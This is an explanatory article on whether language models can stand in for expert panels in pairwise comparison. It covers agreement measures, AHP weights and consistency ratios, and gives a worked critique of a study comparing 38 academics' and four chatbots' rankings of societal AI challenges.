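# Language Models in Place of Human Experts in Pairwise Judgement: Where Their Rankings Agree with People's and Where They Diverge

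## What a model replaces when it replaces an expert, and how agreement is measured

Many decisions rest on judgements that nobody can look up. A city choosing a site for a waste plant has to decide how much noise matters relative to cost, and an editor has to decide which of two manuscripts is better. People usually turn to a panel of specialists for these judgements, and often question them through pairwise comparison, in which panel members look at two items at a time and say which is better or more important, sometimes with a number for how much. Since about 2023, researchers and organisations have increasingly put the same questions to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and used their answers in place of the panel's.

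In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published the law of comparative judgement, a statistical model that turns many verdicts of the form "this one is heavier than that one" into positions on a scale. It works for the extremity of opinions as well as for weights. In the 1970s Thomas Saaty built the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) on the same kind of question. People state on a scale from 1 to 9 how much more one criterion matters than another, and a calculation turns their answers into priority weights that sum to 1. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 thousands of short first-person profiles, drawn from real participants in US surveys, and had it answer as each of them. A model in this role is a synthetic respondent. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 as a model judge, which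 chooses the better of two chatbot answers. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (Wu, 2025) replaced an expert survey with pairwise comparisons by models.

A language model has learned from a very large body of text to estimate which word, or piece of a word, comes next. Given a written request, called a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, draws one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In an example from Argyle and colleagues, "home" is likely to follow "Can you come" and "bananas" is not, but changing "come" to "eat" reverses the odds. The wording of a prompt can therefore change the answer. Because the draw is partly random, the same prompt can also produce different answers, so researchers repeat the request. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and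 Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, ran every model ten times per questionnaire because earlier work had found that most of the gain in stability comes within the first five to ten runs.

Researchers want a substitute for human experts because experts are hard to recruit and expensive to survey. Giarimpampa and colleagues study security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. The analysts there are overworked and often cannot talk about what they do. Only about 44% of people invited to online surveys respond, and the study's own human panel had six professionals. *Human AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* (2026) puts the price of a panel of 100 simulated respondents at about 6 US dollars, whereas a human survey takes weeks and costs far more (though a faulty set-up pushed some of the paper's experiments above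 200 dollars).

Pairwise comparison also requires many judgements, since n items make n(n−1)/2 pairs. Wu wanted to place 123 US federal agencies on a scale from liberal to conservative, which meant comparing 7,503 pairs. Three models judged each pair three times, making more than 67,000 judgements in all, probably more than a panel of political scientists would complete. Wu also chose models because the study was about the mass layoffs at federal agencies in 2025, and an expert questioned afterwards would already know which agencies had lost staff. All three models dated from before the layoffs began.

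### Four tasks and what success would be in each

"Replacing an expert" covers at least four different jobs, and a test that suits one of them can be worthless for another.

A panel's weighting of values expresses what its members care about. If they hold that safety should count twice as much as cost, no later event can prove them wrong. A model's weights can therefore be judged only by how closely they match people's. The comparison should be with the panel's average if a committee will act on that average, or with one person's weights if that person has to decide. The spread of the panel's weights also matters, because a panel split into two opposing camps can have the same average as a panel of moderates, and whoever acts on the result would want to know which it was.

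Judging quality is only partly a matter of taste. Two readers can prefer different styles without either being wrong, but a reader who prefers a text for its reasoning has made an error if its proof is false. A model judge can therefore be tested on whether it matches readers' preferences or on whether it picks the correct text. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 model judges on both. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons that Zheng and colleagues assembled from human preferences. It came twentieth on JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct, and picked the right answer 66% of the time, when random guessing would get 50%. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were in the top three on both.

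When a model estimates a quantity, such as next year's sales or the probability of an accident, the aim is to match the eventual outcome. Until the outcome is known, agreement with experts is a substitute measure, and it is only as good as the experts are. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, rates human domain experts highest for validity but describes them as scarce, with few who know both AI development and the field at risk. Participants wanted to find out whether virtual experts, models that give the judgements a specialist would give, could replace them, and some objected that evidence of the models' validity was lacking. The report recommends running virtual experts through a structured procedure such as a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise over several rounds.

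The remaining job is reporting one's own practice or opinion. An analyst, for example, is the authority on how much of her work her team has automated. A model has no team, so it can only estimate what such a person would answer, usually from a persona prompt, an instruction that gives it a role, profession or demographic profile. The goal might be to match her individual answer, but most surveys need the group's average or the full spread of its answers. Argyle and colleagues aimed only to match the group, and wrote that their result does not imply that a model can simulate a specific individual.

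### Why one kind of success does not bring the others

Suppose 100 specialists rate a criterion on a five-point scale, and half answer 1 and half answer 5. A model that answers 3 every time matches the group's average, but it agrees with no individual specialist and its answers don't vary as theirs do.

Real cases are milder versions of this. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested digital twins, models that receive detailed data about one person and answer as that person. Their accuracy for individuals was 0.748, while random answers scored 0.629 on the same measure. The twins' average answers differed from the human averages by 0.352 standard deviations, and their answers varied too little. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar problem in personality questionnaires, where a low average error often meant only that the model had stayed close to what people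 in general answer. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that the problem also occurs in experiments, where a twin can reproduce the average effect of a treatment but be almost unable to predict which people depart from that average.

High overall agreement can also hide poor agreement within a subgroup. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) includes the original GPT-3 study among its cases. In that study, simulated and real votes correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 overall, but at about 0.02 for political independents in the 2020 data. Independents have no party label that predicts their vote, so the high overall correlation probably depends heavily on voters who do.

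Consistent answers across repeated runs don't show that a model is right. A judge that always chose whichever text came first would agree with itself perfectly. Norman and colleagues found something close to this in Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba. It had the highest test-retest reliability of the judges they checked for it (0.992, where 1 is perfect) and also the strongest order effect, a change in the answer caused only by the order of the options.

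### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. It depends heavily on how ties are treated. Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4 with 58 human labellers, mostly graduate students, whom they counted as experts. On the first question of each conversation, GPT-4 agreed with the labellers 85% of the time, and the labellers agreed with one another 81% of the time. Those figures exclude ties, including cases in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. With ties counted, the figures fall to 66% and 63%. The agreement expected by chance also falls, from 50% to 33%, because there are three possible verdicts instead of two.

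Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for luck. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement to expect by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Full agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and anything worse than chance is negative. Suppose two judges each compare 100 pairs of texts, and each picks option A 85 times:

| | Judge 2 picks A | Judge 2 picks B | Total |
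|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 picks A | 75 | 10 | 85 |
| Judge 1 picks B | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The two judges agree on 80 of the 100 pairs. But two judges who each picked A at random 85% of the time would both pick A on 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of pairs and both pick B on 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%, so they would agree on 74.5% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.22. The table shows that Judge 2 agreed on only five of the 15 pairs on which Judge 1 preferred B. If each judge had picked A half the time, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60.

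This sensitivity to lopsided answers is the usual complaint against kappa. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes two examiners who marked 60 eyes "breeding yes" or "breeding no" and agreed on 53 of them, or 88%. Nearly all the shared verdicts were "yes", and kappa was 0.18. The paper then rearranges the data so that the shared verdicts divide almost evenly between "yes" and "no". Agreement stays at 88%, but kappa rises to 0.77. Studies that report kappa should therefore also report the percentage agreement and some indication of how often each answer came up.

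Raw agreement and kappa must also be calculated on the same comparisons. Norman and colleagues warn that "85% agreement" on MT-Bench goes with a kappa of only about 0.48 and attribute the gap to chance, but chance can't explain all of it. If chance agreement is about one third, 85% agreement would give a kappa near 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 corresponds to about 65% agreement, almost exactly what the 2023 study found when it counted ties. The kappa apparently includes ties, which the 85% figure leaves out.

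Studies still commonly report agreement as a percentage. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) gathered 13 studies in which model judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. These figures are hard to interpret without a kappa, or at least the balance of the labels.

### Rank correlation

When the product is a ranking, the natural comparison is between two orders. Spearman's rank correlation uses the difference d between the two ranks of each item: ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) for n items without ties. Kendall's tau goes back to pairs. It takes the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Both run from −1, for a reversed order, to 1, for an identical one. (Kendall's W, a relative of these, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a whole group of rankers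 agrees.)

Suppose experts rank five risks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and a model ranks the same risks 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences sum to 4, so Spearman's coefficient is 0.8. Two of the ten pairs are in opposite orders, so Kendall's is 0.6. Because the two coefficients differ for the same rankings, readers need to know which one a study reports. The model also puts the wrong risk first, and the top risk may be all the user cared about. With only five items, a random order would score 0.8 or higher on Spearman's coefficient about one time in fifteen (8 of the 120 possible orders).

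Correlation of any kind ignores level. A model that marks every essay exactly two points too low correlates perfectly with the examiner and never once agrees with her. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) for this reason uses correlation only as a first step and then computes kappa. For Wu's agencies correlation was enough, because only their relative positions mattered. The models' scores correlated at 0.80 to 0.90 with scores from a 2014 survey of more than 1,500 federal executives. (These are Pearson correlations, which use the scores themselves instead of ranks.)

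### The human ceiling

Experts disagree with one another, so it would be unreasonable to expect a model to agree with them more closely than they agree among themselves. The human ceiling is the level of agreement that people reach with each other or with their own earlier answers. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built on Brazilian university entrance exams, two human reviewers graded the same answers and reached a kappa of 0.82. The model judge reached 0.69 with one reviewer and 0.64 with the other, which is good agreement by ordinary standards but clearly lower than the agreement between the two humans. *Judge's Verdict* measures how many standard deviations a model's kappa lies from the typical human's, to show whether the model would stand out in a group of human graders.

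Small samples make the ceiling, which is the level of agreement among people, uncertain. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) found a kappa of 0.80 among people comparing answers to coding problems and 0.78 between people and model judges. But the human check used six annotators and 32 comparisons, and the researchers had chosen comparisons on which at least two model judges agreed, which favors the models.

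For opinions, the better ceiling on a model's accuracy is how often people repeat their own answers when asked again. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, questioned 1,052 US adults twice, two weeks apart, and people gave the same answers 79.5% of the time. Predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone was right 59.3% of the time, which gives a floor. In the study's current version, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, simulations based only on demographic facts scored 60.4%, barely above that floor. Simulations based on a two-hour interview plus survey answers scored 72.8%, about two thirds of the way from floor to ceiling.

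"Ceiling" is a slightly misleading word, because a model can exceed it without being better than people. Suppose 80% of people prefer A on every question. Two people picked at random agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a model that always answers A agrees with a random person 80% of the time. This effect may partly explain why GPT-4 agreed with the labellers 85% of the time when they agreed with each other 81% of the time; Zheng and colleagues interpret the result as closeness to the majority. A model that follows the majority suits a user who wants the majority's choice but fails one who wants the range of opinion. Where an outcome will settle the question, agreement among experts doesn't limit how accurate a model can be, since it could in principle be more accurate than every one of them.

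## How pairwise judgements become weights and how consistency is checked

To compare a panel's ranking with a model's, a study must first calculate both rankings from many separate answers. This calculation gives tidy weights for almost any set of answers, even ones that contradict each other.

### From answers to weights

Roseanna Saaty (1987), in *The Analytic Hierarchy Process*, sets out AHP's scale: 1 means equal importance, 3 moderately greater importance, 5 strong, 7 very strong and 9 extreme, and the even numbers are for compromises. Judges compare each pair only once, because if safety is 3 times as important as cost, cost must be one third as important as safety. Three items therefore need 3 judgements, and ten need 45.

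The answers go into a table called a reciprocal matrix. The entry a_ij, in row i and column j, is the number of times item i outweighs item j. Suppose a planner choosing a site for a waste plant judges safety 3 times as important as cost and 5 times as important as noise, and cost twice as important as noise:

| | Safety | Cost | Noise | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.65 |
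| Cost | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.23 |
| Noise | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.12 |

The planner's answers are slightly inconsistent. If safety is 3 times as important as cost and cost is 2 times as important as noise, safety should be 6 times as important as noise, but the planner said 5. If the planner had said 6, all three columns would be in the same proportions, and rescaling any of them to sum to 1 would give the weights. Instead, the columns give safety weights between 0.625 and 0.667, so AHP computes a compromise.

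The compromise is the matrix's principal eigenvector, the set of weights w that satisfies

A w = λmax w,

where A is the matrix and λmax is its largest eigenvalue. For safety, this means that its weight equals (1 × w₁ + 3 × w₂ + 5 × w₃) / λmax. Each term in the bracket is an estimate of safety's weight from one comparison, and the eigenvector makes every item's weight proportional to the sum of its estimates. Software finds it by multiplying the matrix by itself until the proportions settle.

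With three items, an exact shortcut is to multiply the numbers in each row, take the cube root, and divide each root by the sum of all three. The planner's rows have roots of 2.47, 0.87 and 0.46, which give weights of 0.65, 0.23 and 0.12. With more items the shortcut is only approximate, and Saaty warns that it can change the order of the items. Bana e Costa and Vansnick object to the eigenvector itself, because a judge may prefer A to B more strongly than C to D and still get weights that imply the opposite.

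A full AHP study repeats the procedure for the options under each criterion. Saaty used it to help her son choose a college. Swarthmore did best on reputation and academics, but nearly half the total weight was on ambience, on which Northwestern scored 0.54 and Swarthmore 0.03. Multiplying each college's scores by the criteria weights and adding the results put Northwestern first, by 0.39 to 0.27.

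The result can also depend on which options are on the list. In another of Saaty's examples, tax-free bonds rank above securities, 0.54 to 0.46. Adding a savings account to the list puts securities above bonds, 0.36 to 0.30, even though the judgements comparing those two stay the same. A fair comparison between a model and a panel therefore requires the same list for both.

### The consistency ratio

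λmax also shows how badly the answers clash. It equals n, the number of items, when they fit together perfectly, and is larger otherwise. The consistency index is

CI = (λmax − n) / (n − 1).

One way to get λmax is to multiply each column's total by that item's weight and add the results. For the planner this is 1.5333 × 0.6483 + 4.5 × 0.2297 + 8 × 0.1220, or about 3.004, so CI is about 0.002.

AHP judges whether that is small by dividing it by the random index, the average CI of 500 matrices filled with random numbers from the scale. The random index is 0.58 for three items, 0.90 for four and 1.12 for five. The planner's consistency ratio (CR) is therefore about 0.003, far below the usual limit of 0.10. A CR of 1 would mean the answers were as inconsistent as random ones. Saaty advises against a much stricter limit, such as 0.01, because some inconsistency leaves room for new knowledge to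 change people's preferences.

Suppose a judge finds safety 3 times as important as cost, cost 3 times as important as noise, and noise 3 times as important as safety. Every row of the matrix contains 1, 3 and 1/3, which multiply to 1, so every weight is one third. A judge who finds all three criteria equally important gets the same weights, so someone who sees only the weights can't tell whether the judge had a balanced view or no coherent view. Only the CR distinguishes the two cases. The circular judgements have a λmax of 4.333, a CI of 0.667 and a CR of about 1.15, while the equal judgements have a CR of 0.

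With three items, a loop can't pass the test if the judge uses only whole numbers and their reciprocals, since even the mildest loop (2, 2 and 1/2) has a CR of 0.43. But a larger matrix can contain a loop and still pass. Suppose three of five items form that same loop, each of the three is judged 3 times as important as either of the other two, and those two are judged equal. The CR is then about 0.07.

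### A coherent judge can still be wrong

If a second planner reverses all of the first planner's answers, so that noise matters most and safety least, the weights become 0.11, 0.31 and 0.58, but the CR stays at 0.003. If the panel agrees with the first planner and the model with the second, both pass the test with the same CR. A low CR therefore can't show that a model's judgements match an expert's. A model that answered "equal" to every question would have an even lower CR, 0.

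When Thomas Saaty introduced the method in *A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures* (1977), he also noted that better consistency does not make an answer more accurate. He tested AHP on questions with known answers. In one test, pairwise judgements of how far six cities are from Philadelphia gave an inconsistency of 0.08 by his calculation. The resulting order was right and most of the weights were close, but Montreal's was 0.027 instead of 0.019, more than 40% too high. He also compared the 1 to 9 scale with 25 others. The 1 to 9 scale came closest to the true values overall, though it did not always give the most consistent answers.

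Among model judges, too, greater consistency does not always mean greater accuracy. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that models that reasoned step by step before choosing between two texts were more accurate than models that answered at once, but their choices formed more loops, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Anyone choosing between the two methods by consistency would have picked the less accurate one.

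### Combining several judges

Groups usually combine their matrices entry by entry with the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n numbers. Forman and Peniwati (1996), in *Aggregating Individual Judgments and Priorities with the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, explain why the ordinary average is unsuitable. If one member says A is 9 times as important as B and another says B is 9 times as important as A, the ordinary average of 9 and 1/9 is about 4.6, so A would be 4.6 times as important as B and B would also be 4.6 times as important as A. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions, which makes A and B equally important.

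A group can combine its members' judgements before calculating weights, or calculate each member's weights first and then average them. According to *My part is bigger than yours* (2024), combining the judgements suits experts who have agreed on a common framework beforehand. One argument for averaging the weights is that, when weights are calculated from eigenvectors, combining the judgements can rank B above A even if every member ranks A above B. Both methods give the same result when the weights are calculated from the geometric means of the comparison matrix's rows.

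Like any average, both methods hide disagreement. If the two planners with opposite views form a panel, every entry in the combined matrix is 1 and the CR is 0, as for the indifferent judge. The same can happen when researchers combine repeated runs of one model, so they need the individual matrices as well as the combined one.

### Comparisons that only name a winner

Many studies ask only which item is better. The usual way to turn such answers into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a strength θ and sets the probability that item i beats item j at

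P(i beats j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ).

A computer then finds the strengths that best fit the observed wins. If A beats B 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1. If B also beats C 75% of the time, the predicted odds of A beating C are 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. These odds multiply as consistent AHP ratios do, but they measure how often one item beats another, whereas AHP ratios measure how much more important it is. A model judge that picks A in every run because it rates A slightly higher produces the same data as one that rates A far higher.

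The strengths fitted by a Bradley-Terry model don't show loops either. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time, the best-fitting strengths are all equal. The model has no built-in consistency ratio, so researchers have to look for loops separately.

### How consistent language models are

In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a large collection of preferences between long answers to questions, GPT-4o's choices formed loops in 4.7% of the groups of three answers that could be tested, compared with 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Random choices would produce loops in 25% of groups, so all three models did better than chance. Such rates are hard to compare across studies because the definitions differ. *TrustJudge* (2025), for example, also counts a violation when A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C.

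*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo's judgements formed loops more often when the options were close. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo produced more loops than GPT-4-Turbo whether or not the options were close. Both models are now long out of date.

*Doc2AHP* (Hongjia Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had models fill in AHP matrices to weight the criteria for choosing a family hotel, with five runs per method. Working alone, GPT-5.2 averaged a CR of 0.043, and 89% of its matrices were below 0.10, but the worst reached 0.317, so a good average doesn't guarantee that any particular matrix is usable. The older Llama 3.1 70B passed almost as often (87%), but its average CR was 0.141 and its worst was 1.39, higher than the circular judge's.

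The loops might come from random noise around a single underlying ranking, in which case more repetitions would solve the problem. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this on seven open-weight models. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: US cities by population, isotopes by half-life, jokes, and moral dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. Every pair appeared in both orders and under four wordings. If the answers came from a single ranking with noise, and A usually beat B and B usually beat C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beat B and as B beat C. The models broke this rule too often for noise to explain, even within a single wording and order.

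A mixture of several rankings often predicted the models' answers better than a single ranking did. DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed to have one ranking of cities that put Denver, really the 19th largest, in 41st place, and others that put it third. Human answers to the moral dilemmas were also a mixture, but they came from many people, and a single specialist might well be more coherent. The evidence for a mixture is weaker than the evidence against a single ranking, because Chawla and colleagues could not rule out errors that are correlated across items. The models were also fairly small, and a single ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B in three of the four tasks. Where there is a mixture, repeating the question makes the average more precise, but that average may not match any of the individual rankings.

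### Repairing inconsistent answers

When a matrix fails the test, Roseanna Saaty advises studying the problem again and revising the judgements. Researchers who use models often have software revise them. He, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process*, loosened the limit to 0.15. If a matrix still fails, their program overwrites the entries that clash most with the others, and if that isn't enough, it asks the model for new comparisons. The AHP score counts for more in the final verdict when the CR is lower, so a matrix of nothing but 1s would get full weight.

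Wu and colleagues instead calculate the weights that best fit the models' combined answers, within limits set by a "leader" model. This slightly improved the ranking of the top hotels and brought every matrix's CR below 0.10. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest of the three models tested, now had the lowest average CR (0.014), compared with 0.033 for GPT-5.2. After automatic repair, the CR reflects the software more than the judge's own consistency.

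Maceika, Bugajev and Šostak (2025), in *Improving AHP consistency through cognitive collaboration with large language models*, object that automatic repair can produce a consistent matrix that no longer reflects what the expert meant. Most of the 24 works on consistency they reviewed measure success by numbers such as the CR, not by whether the expert accepts the result. They propose having a chatbot explain in plain words which judgements conflict and letting the expert decide what to change. They have not yet tested this with real experts, but they give one constructed example. In a matrix of four criteria for construction projects, they reversed one judgement, making the psychological criterion 3 times as important as the economic one instead of a third as important. This raised the CR to 0.223.

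The arithmetic can't show which answer is the mistake. One way to repair the matrix is to restore the original judgement. Another is to keep the reversed one and change two others, making the psychological criterion 3 times as important as the strategic one (instead of a third) and 9 times as important as location (instead of twice):

| Matrix | Psychological | Economic | Strategic | Location | CR |
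|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the reversed judgement | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Original judgement restored | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.002 |
| Two other judgements changed | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Both repairs easily pass the consistency check, but the first gives the psychological criterion a weight of 0.14 and the second gives it 0.54. A program that makes as few changes as possible would choose the first. That would be correct here because the error was planted, but with a real expert's judgements, only the expert could say which repair is right.

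Maceika and colleagues gave the faulty matrix to ChatGPT 5.2, told it that the CR was too high, and asked for an explanation. It named two groups of three criteria that clashed, and both contained the reversed judgement, so an expert would have known where to look. But it wrongly explained the first group by describing the psychological criterion as "close to" the strategic one, when the answers implied that it was 3 times as important. It also advised the expert to soften the "extreme 5s", which were in the original matrix. An expert who followed that advice would have changed sound judgements, so a conversation can also pull the result away from the expert's own view.

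## A comparison of 38 academics and four chatbots on the challenges posed by AI

*Evaluating the Societal Impact of AI* (Srđević, 2025) compares the weights that 38 academics and four chatbots gave to six challenges AI poses for society. Between August and November 2024, both groups compared the challenges in pairs using the same analytic hierarchy process (AHP) matrix. They ranked the same challenge first but agreed on little else.

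### The list, the matrix and the participants

The study started with ChatGPT. Srđević asked it for ten major challenges and then asked it to put them in order of importance. From these answers, online sources, conference papers, journal articles and the advice of academics in several countries, Srđević compiled a list of six:

- C1, data privacy and security: protecting the personal data that AI systems rely on.
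- C2, economic disruption: automation, unemployment and inequality.
- C3, ethical and moral considerations: bias, privacy concerns and harmful uses of AI.
- C4, resource and infrastructure limitations: the computing power that AI needs and that some regions lack.
- C5, social and cultural resistance: distrust of AI and clashes with existing norms.
- C6, regulation and governance: the difficulty governments have in keeping up.

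The list mixes two kinds of problem. Resource limits and social resistance are mostly obstacles to the spread of AI, while economic disruption and breaches of privacy are harms AI might cause. A participant who took "challenge" to mean a danger to society would probably rank the obstacles low, but one thinking of the difficulties of introducing AI might not. Privacy also comes up twice, under C1 and in the description of C3.

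The six challenges form 15 pairs. Each participant filled in the 15 cells above the matrix's diagonal, writing a whole number if the challenge in the row mattered more and a fraction if the one in the column did. The instructions mistakenly gave two values for "strongly more important", using 5 in one example and 7 in the next (written as 1/7 because the column's challenge was more important). On Saaty's scale, 7 means very strong importance. The mistake could have changed how extreme some answers were, but it gave participants no reason to prefer one challenge to another.

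Srđević sent the questionnaire to 52 people chosen at random from a personal email list, most of them academic colleagues in 15 countries across Europe and the United States. Eight did not reply or felt unqualified to answer. Of the 44 who returned it (43 elsewhere in the paper), Srđević dropped six for very inconsistent answers, leaving 38 professors, researchers and doctoral students. Their fields included engineering, economics and telecommunications. All had some familiarity with AI, but Srđević did not require expertise in its risks, so they are better described as well-informed academics than as specialists.

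The non-human group consisted of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Perplexity and DedaAI, a chatbot that had not yet launched. Each received the same empty matrix and explanation as the academics. Srđević does not name the models behind the chatbots and apparently took one answer from each. The systems are now at least two years old, and without version names nobody can repeat the test on the same ones.

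Many of the academics already used chatbots in their daily work. They filled in the questionnaire remotely, as a Word document, and Srđević did not discuss their use of chatbots with them before or during the experiment. Some could have asked ChatGPT for help, which would have made the academics and the chatbots look more alike than they are. There is no sign that anyone did, but the study would not have detected it.

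### The two sets of weights

Srđević calculated each participant's weights with the eigenvector method, took the geometric mean of those weights within each group, and rescaled the results to sum to 1. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, an AI consultancy's summary of the study, lists all twelve group weights. They add up to the subtotals in Srđević's own text:

| Challenge | Academics' weight | Academics' rank | Chatbots' weight | Chatbots' rank |
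|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 Data privacy and security | 0.259 | 1 | 0.445 | 1 |
| C2 Economic disruption | 0.166 | 4 | 0.225 | 2 |
| C3 Ethical and moral considerations | 0.226 | 2 | 0.110 | 3 |
| C4 Resource and infrastructure limitations | 0.085 | 6 | 0.101 | 4 |
| C5 Social and cultural resistance | 0.093 | 5 | 0.069 | 5 |
| C6 Regulation and governance | 0.171 | 3 | 0.050 | 6 |

Both groups put data privacy first. The academics then chose ethics and governance, while the chatbots chose economic disruption and put governance last. The weights place social and cultural resistance fifth for both groups, above resource limits for the academics and above governance for the chatbots. This contradicts the abstract, where Srđević writes that both groups gave such resistance the lowest importance.

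The chatbots' weights are also more concentrated. Their top two challenges have 67% of the total weight, compared with 48.5% for the academics' top two. The chatbots' first challenge weighs about nine times as much as their last, compared with about three times for the academics. Averaging flattens opposing views, so it could explain part of this difference, but it is probably not the main reason. By Srđević's measure, members' weights lie nearly as far from their group's weights among the chatbots (0.037) as among the academics (0.04).

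That measure also gives a rough idea of the size of the gap between the groups. The formula in the paper adds up the differences over all six challenges, but a total of 0.04 would mean that the 38 academics gave almost identical weights, so the published figures are probably averages per challenge. Calculated that way, the gap between the two groups is 0.087, about twice the distance between a typical member and their own group. Srđević interprets the low figures as confirming the "competency and quality" of both groups, but they measure how much a group's members agree, and members can agree on a poor answer.

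The chatbots were more consistent on average, with a mean CR of 0.061 against 0.093 for the academics. ChatGPT scored 0.035, DedaAI 0.041 and Perplexity 0.044, but Gemini's 0.123 was above the usual limit of 0.10. Among the academics, 24 of the 38 were below the limit. Srđević removed six people for inconsistency but kept two with CRs of about 0.26, and does not give the cut-off. Including the six would have raised the academics' mean.

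One academic had a CR of 0 after writing 1 in every cell. This participant explained that all six challenges were equally important because any of them could build up into a critical threat if left unmanaged.

### How closely the rankings agree

Srđević describes where the two rankings match and differ but does not calculate a correlation. The differences in rank are 0, 2, 1, 2, 0 and 3, and their squares sum to 18, so Spearman's coefficient is 1 − (6 × 18) / (6 × 35), or about 0.49. Of the 15 pairs of challenges, the two groups put ten in the same order and five in opposite orders, and three of those five involve governance. Kendall's coefficient is therefore (10 − 5) / 15, or about 0.33.

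With only six items, chance could easily produce this much agreement. Of the 720 possible orders, 128 (18%) would match the academics' ranking at least as well on Spearman's coefficient, and 169 (23%) on Kendall's. Spearman's coefficient would have to be at least 0.83 for fewer than 5% of random orders to match it. Six items are also too few to rule out a substantial correlation, so the result doesn't show that chatbots and academics disagree in general.

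The agreement also depends almost entirely on data privacy. Without it, the groups order five of the ten remaining pairs of challenges the same way and five the opposite way, so Kendall's coefficient falls to 0. Spearman's falls to 0.10. The Pearson correlation between the weights also falls, from 0.66 for all six challenges to 0.22 without privacy.

Some of the academics' ranks rest on very small differences. For example, governance has a weight of 0.171 and economic disruption 0.166. If slightly different answers from a few people had swapped the two, Spearman's coefficient would have risen from 0.49 to 0.71, although the academics' views would have been practically the same. The sizes of the gaps are therefore more useful than the ranks to users who need the weights themselves. In the main disagreements, the chatbots gave privacy far more weight than the academics did, and ethics and governance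 far less.

There is also no human benchmark to compare 0.49 with, because Srđević reports each academic's distance from the group but not how well one part of the group predicts another. If the rankings of two random halves of the academics correlated at 0.9, the chatbots would look like outsiders, but at 0.5 they would fit in well.

### The chatbots' ranking follows the order of the list

The chatbots' combined ranking is C1, C2, C3, C4, C5, C6, the order in which the questionnaire listed the challenges. Srđević's text does not discuss this match. Ranking the challenges by number, without considering their content, would therefore have produced the same correlation of 0.49 with the academics' ranking.

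A random ranking would match the list's order only once in 720 times, so coincidence is unlikely. There are at least two other explanations. The chatbots may have favored the challenges in that order on their merits, which is not absurd, or they may have ranked some higher because they came earlier in the list. *Reasoning to Rank* (2026) found such an order effect in a test of product recommendations, where DeepSeek-R1 ranked the same product higher when it came first.

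The list may also have reflected ChatGPT's own priorities, since ChatGPT had ranked ten challenges before Srđević chose the six. This is less likely because Srđević writes that the six are in no particular order, and the first five are in alphabetical order.

The layout of an AHP matrix could also make the rankings depend on the order in which the challenges are listed. Participants fill in only the cells above the diagonal, where the row's challenge always comes earlier in the list than the column's. A whole number above 1 always favors the earlier challenge, and favoring the later one requires a fraction. A chatbot that tended to write whole numbers would therefore favor the challenges at the top of the list, regardless of what they were.

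Suppose a chatbot simply counted along each row, writing 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 in the first, 2, 3, 4, 5 in the second, and so on. Its weights would be close to those of the four chatbots:

| | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 | C6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting along the rows | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| The four chatbots | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| The 38 academics | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

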